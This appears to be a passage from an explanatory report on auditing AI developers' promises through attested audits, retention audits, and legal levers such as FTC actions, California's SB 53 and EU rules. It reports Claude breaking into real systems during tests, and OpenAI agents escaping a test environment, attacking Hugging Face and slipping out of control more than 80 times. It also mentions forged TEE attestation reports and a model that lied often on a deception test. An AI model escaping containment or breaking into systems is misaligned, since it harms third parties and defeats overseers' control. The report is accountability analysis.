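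To reduce the computation an audit needs, the design lets a developer have a reduced-precision copy audited and then serve the full model. A TEE makes the copy and signs a statement linking the two models' hashes. The statement proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the reduced model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the GPU version, though the two also had different prompt length limits, so precision may not explain the whole gap. A customer should ask which version the auditor tested.

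Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later results for small models were better. On *OpenPcc*'s H100 server, hardware protection slowed text generation by only a few per cent. But that server ran a private AI service, so the result doesn't measure the overhead of a finished audit system. Models that need many GPUs are also harder to attest.

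A model with unchanged weights can still behave differently under new instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) proposes a signed record for AI that helps public agencies score grant applications. The record also identifies the prompt template and scoring rules, and it includes hashes of the application as the applicant submitted it and as the model received it. The paper also describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt its attestation policy approves. A chatbot audit would need the same kind of detail, and would also need to cover the filters and tools.

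Physical attacks are a more serious problem than they seemed when *Attestable Audits* appeared. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to protect against someone with physical access to the machine, and suggested Intel and AMD hardware as alternatives to Amazon's. Researchers have since used TEE.fail and similar attacks to forge reports on such chips. A developer that owned the server could use a forged report to attach a good score to a model that was never tested. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make this harder, but breaking any one TEE could then leak the weights and the test questions.

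Attestation also can't improve a poor test. Bicakci writes that it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". Customers still need to know what the test measured, which is hard to find out when the auditor keeps the questions secret to stop developers from training on them.

### A sample audit request

Suppose a group of API customers wants evidence for Anthropic's ordinary 30-day deletion promise. They could ask an auditor to examine this claim:

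> Anthropic deleted prompts and outputs within 30 days for requests that customers without zero data retention sent to its API between 1 January and 31 March 2027. It kept data longer only when the law required it to, when its safety systems flagged the data, or when customers stored the data through features with a published longer retention period.

The last ordinary deletions are due by 30 April, so the auditor starts searching on 3 May. The request to Anthropic would include the following:

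| Evidence | What the auditor asks for | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A count of all requests from billing records, and a list of every database, log, backup and supplier that could hold a copy | A copy that the deletion job never covered |
| Sample | 300 requests that the auditor picks at random, plus 20 from each storage region, to look up in every place on the list | Deletion that fails for some requests |
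| Test prompts | Permission to search for unique phrases that the auditor sent from accounts Anthropic couldn't recognise | Copies without the original request number |
| Logs | Records of every deletion run, including failures and retries | A job that stopped or skipped records |
| Configuration history | Every change to the retention settings since 1 January, with its date and approver | A longer period in February that someone corrected before the audit |
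| Deletion evidence | An attempt to restore backups from January, and records of destroyed encryption keys | Backups that are still readable after the promised period |
| Exceptions | The number of requests kept under each exception, and 50 for the auditor to examine | Staff or software using an exception too broadly |

The list of places needs the most care, because a company can overlook some of its own data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. An auditor who sampled only from the original 141,000 would have missed it too. In the retention audit, the auditor can compare the count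 from the storage systems with a separate count from billing records.

Sampling each region matters too. If one small region handled 0.2 per cent of requests and never deleted anything, a random sample of 300 would include none of its requests about 55 per cent of the time. The 20 requests from that region would expose the fault. The auditor should also send ten test prompts in the last week of April. These should still be in storage on 3 May, so if the search can't find them, its failure to find older requests isn't evidence that they were deleted.

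The auditor then compares the totals. Suppose 50 million requests were due for deletion and the logs record 49,988,000 deletions. Of the remaining 12,000, Anthropic attributes 11,700 to safety flags and 250 to legal orders. The other 50 have no explanation. That is only one request in a million, but the auditor should find out whether they were scattered errors or all came from one customer whose data Anthropic never deletes.

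The customers could share the cost, or Anthropic could pay a fixed fee before the work starts. Either way, the contract should let Anthropic redact server names and misuse-detection rules, but not the number of failures, the systems left out of the audit or the auditor's conclusion. If Anthropic refuses to provide something on the list, the auditor should name it in the published report and limit the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports.

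## Using legal powers when a developer will not show its evidence

If a developer refuses to show an auditor its evidence, the auditor can only report the refusal. Governments, courts and some customers can demand the evidence, with penalties for a company that withholds it or lies. Officials hold most of these powers, so other people usually have to persuade an official to act, bring a lawsuit, or negotiate access before they need it.

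| Power | Who can start it | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC, though anyone can send it a complaint | Internal documents, data and sworn answers | The public may see nothing unless the FTC brings a case |
| European data protection investigation | A national regulator, often after a complaint | Records, systems and premises | It covers only personal data |
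| Court-ordered disclosure | A party to a lawsuit | Documents and testimony relevant to the case | Judges often keep sensitive material confidential |
| Contractual audit | A customer whose contract allows it | Whatever the contract lists | The provider may offer an existing audit report instead |
| Report by an employee | Someone who works for the developer | What that person has seen | Legal protection depends on the subject and the recipient |

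### FTC cases over broken promises

The FTC enforces a US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company promises to delete data and then keeps it, the FTC can treat the promise as deception. Private citizens can't sue under this law.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, began telling users in July 2018 that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on for most users until April 2019, and they couldn't turn it off. Only people in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union had a choice. A checker who tested the app only from Chicago would therefore have missed the broken promise.

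Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company did not delete any of them until at least October 2019. Meanwhile, the company used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology and sold some of that technology to businesses.

In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Everalbum agreed to delete the photos, the facial data it had taken without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. If the company had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of what it had gained from them. Outsiders can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model, but a company that breaks an FTC order risks a fine for each violation.

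In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. Amazon had told parents they could delete recordings, but the agencies alleged that it kept written transcripts of some deleted recordings. Amazon disputed the claims and paid $25 million to settle. It also had to delete inactive child accounts and stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. Unlike Everalbum, it did not have to delete models it had already trained.

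Amazon paid a fine, unlike Everalbum, because the Alexa case involved a children's privacy rule that carries penalties. A first case of ordinary deception usually leads only to an order, with fines if the company breaks it.

The FTC's more recent decisions suggest that it still pursues false claims about AI products but has become less willing to punish companies for how others might use their products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said testing showed the tool was only 53 per cent accurate. That December it withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of making fake reviews easy to produce. A broken retention promise is more like the Workado case, because it concerns what a company said about its own product.

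The agency is also investigating the largest developers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, says the investigation began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts. The FTC also planned to request information from METR. A demand to METR could obtain evidence that METR holds but Anthropic has stopped it from publishing. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Being investigated does not mean a company has been accused of wrongdoing, and the investigation may end without public findings.

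### California's demands to OpenAI

State attorneys general can also demand documents and sue. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

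The lawsuit suggests that such a demand can produce an admission without the details behind it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An outsider testing ChatGPT could not have discovered that. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If that is accurate, the state spent weeks without learning the details of most of the incidents. It can now ask a judge to order fuller disclosure.

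Part of California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close monitoring, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be relevant to whether California is treating the company fairly, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

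Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation of its law against deceptive practices. The Florida case concerns ChatGPT's safety as a product, so it is less likely to produce evidence about retention or training.

Private groups can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws in Bonta's case. On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).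 The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the groups may have to show that they did before they can obtain much evidence.

### Regulators and contracts in Europe

European data protection regulators can inspect a company's systems and premises and order it to hand over information or delete data. They can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher. People can complain to a regulator free of charge about how a company has handled their own data, without having to prove a financial loss. A complaint is therefore the natural next step for a European who gets an evasive answer to a data access request.

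According to Constantin, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run six months of public information advertising. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so anyone who cites the fine should check the outcome.

Regulators could also examine Project Lily, OpenAI's use of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. Constantin points out that OpenAI could not avoid its duty to inform users by arguing that the contractors could not identify them, because Europe's top court judges that duty from the position of the company that collects the data. A regulator would still have to decide whether OpenAI's notices were clear enough, and could demand dated copies of the help page that OpenAI pointed to after the story appeared.

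European law also gives business customers a right to audit providers that process personal data on their behalf. The contract must allow the customer, or an auditor it appoints, to inspect the provider's compliance. EU banks have further inspection rights over technology suppliers that support critical functions. Providers often try to satisfy customers with a SOC 2 report and charge for anything more. Someone using a personal ChatGPT account has no comparable right.

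Before signing, a customer should check that the audit clause covers subcontractors, lets the auditor search stored data as well as read policies, and permits an extra audit if there is evidence of a broken promise. The clause should also stay in force long enough to check promises that fall due after the contract ends. If the contract and the clause both end on 31 March, the customer can't use the clause to check that the provider deleted the last prompts by 30 April.

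### The lawsuit over Gemini and private messages

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. A court can also order a developer to keep data it would otherwise erase, as happened with deleted ChatGPT conversations in the newspaper case. People suing over privacy could use the same powers to get evidence about a disputed default setting.

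Thele v. Google, filed in California in November 2025, is one example. The plaintiffs accuse Google of giving Gemini access by default in October to people's Gmail, Chat and Meet communications (Briceño, 2025). They say users previously had to turn this access on. The claim relies on a 1967 California law that bans secretly recording confidential communications and lets private individuals sue.

Google says that Gmail's "smart features", which are on by default in the US, let it use the content of emails to help people write messages and suggest calendar events. It says Gemini's separate Deep Research feature needs the user's permission to read Gmail. When a reporter asked the Gemini app to summarise an email, it also requested permission. That test is evidence against the broadest version of the claim, that Gemini reads everyone's email without asking. But it covers only one way Gemini might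 access email, and it can't show what Google changed in October or what the smart features do in the background.

Google's internal records of the default settings could answer both questions. The accusation alone is not evidence that Google broke the law. Briceño wrote nine days after the plaintiffs filed the lawsuit, so its status may have changed since then, and the court docket would show the current status.

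### Protected reports by employees

Employees may know that a developer has broken a promise long before a regulator does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some employees of companies that train the largest AI models when they report a suspected violation of that law, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

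An employee who claims retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The largest developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it. The protections also don't cover reports to journalists. An engineer who finds deleted chats on an old backup would also struggle to argue that this is a catastrophic risk. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. The engineer could rely on that law to report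 a deceptive privacy promise.

The public may never learn of a report made this way, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of them without names.

### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one and follow it. The EU AI Act imposes related duties, and companies can show they comply by following an official code of practice that calls for such a framework.

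| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same, after amendments in 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
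| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Allows penalties for false statements | Allows fines for misleading information given to the European Commission |
| Breaking the framework | A violation | A violation | Possible evidence that the developer failed to manage serious risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
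| Who can seek penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Only governments can collect these penalties. A company that builds a product on another developer's model can file a formal complaint with the European Commission, which can demand documents and access to the model. In California, a private plaintiff might try to base an unfair competition claim on a breach of SB 53, because SB 53 doesn't limit remedies under existing law. A judge could still decide that only the attorney general may enforce SB 53.

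For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. An early version of SB 53 set California's maximum at $10 million, but legislators lowered it before passing the bill.

SB 53 is more relevant to weight security than to privacy. A developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and the developer must then follow that description. But the clause on weights makes theft a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could have its weights stolen and have no duty under that clause to tell the state. A promise to delete prompts within 30 days normally has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the FTC or a privacy regulator would have to enforce it.

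### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research once the model posed a "High" cybersecurity risk. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High as a precaution and "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put the safeguards against deception and sabotage in place.

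OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the safeguards were required only for a model that combined High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the system card.

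The clarification creates two problems for OpenAI. The company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgment to decide that the model lacked it. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have resolved the ambiguity before release. If the clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

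SB 53 excuses a developer's false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception could protect what OpenAI wrote in the system card. It does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the original wording required and whether it was legally binding at the time.

The July attack on Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's position on later models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the agents had worked independently for days. That looks like long-range autonomy, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

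The Midas Project's second allegation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. By mid-September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

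Anyone can read the three system cards and confirm that the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, which would be consistent with the framework. But SB 53 also requires a developer releasing a new model to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. A subpoena could establish whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If the state treated the three releases as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

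Neither allegation has led to a known official finding. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The first page of the November complaint against OpenAI cites unfair competition and nuisance law but not SB 53.

### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

If regulators can punish a company for breaking its published promises, its lawyers have a reason to weaken those promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives Anthropic as an example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the purposes of the law. Gallagher says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises stayed in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which wants stricter rules,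 but anyone can compare the two documents.

Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, but this is weaker evidence. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old version created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Neither explanation involves legal liability, and Anthropic had already chosen a different document to satisfy SB 53.

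The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators, however, covers loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not assess. The regulatory framework's four categories match the four risks in the EU's code of practice, so European rules probably led OpenAI to promise more. A law that specifies what a framework must cover limits how far a company can reduce its promises.

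Companies can still make the required promises vague. In August 2025 xAI made a precise promise not to release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but outsiders could see the discrepancy at once. The February dispute over OpenAI's wording was much harder to settle, and that difference gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of a company's promises.

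Privacy promises have remained firmer, even though the FTC has punished deception for decades. Anthropic, for example, still promises not to train on business customers' data without permission. Business customers refuse to buy products without such assurances, so a developer that weakened them would lose sales. Few customers choose a chatbot for its safety framework, so a developer would lose much less by weakening the framework if the law set no minimum.
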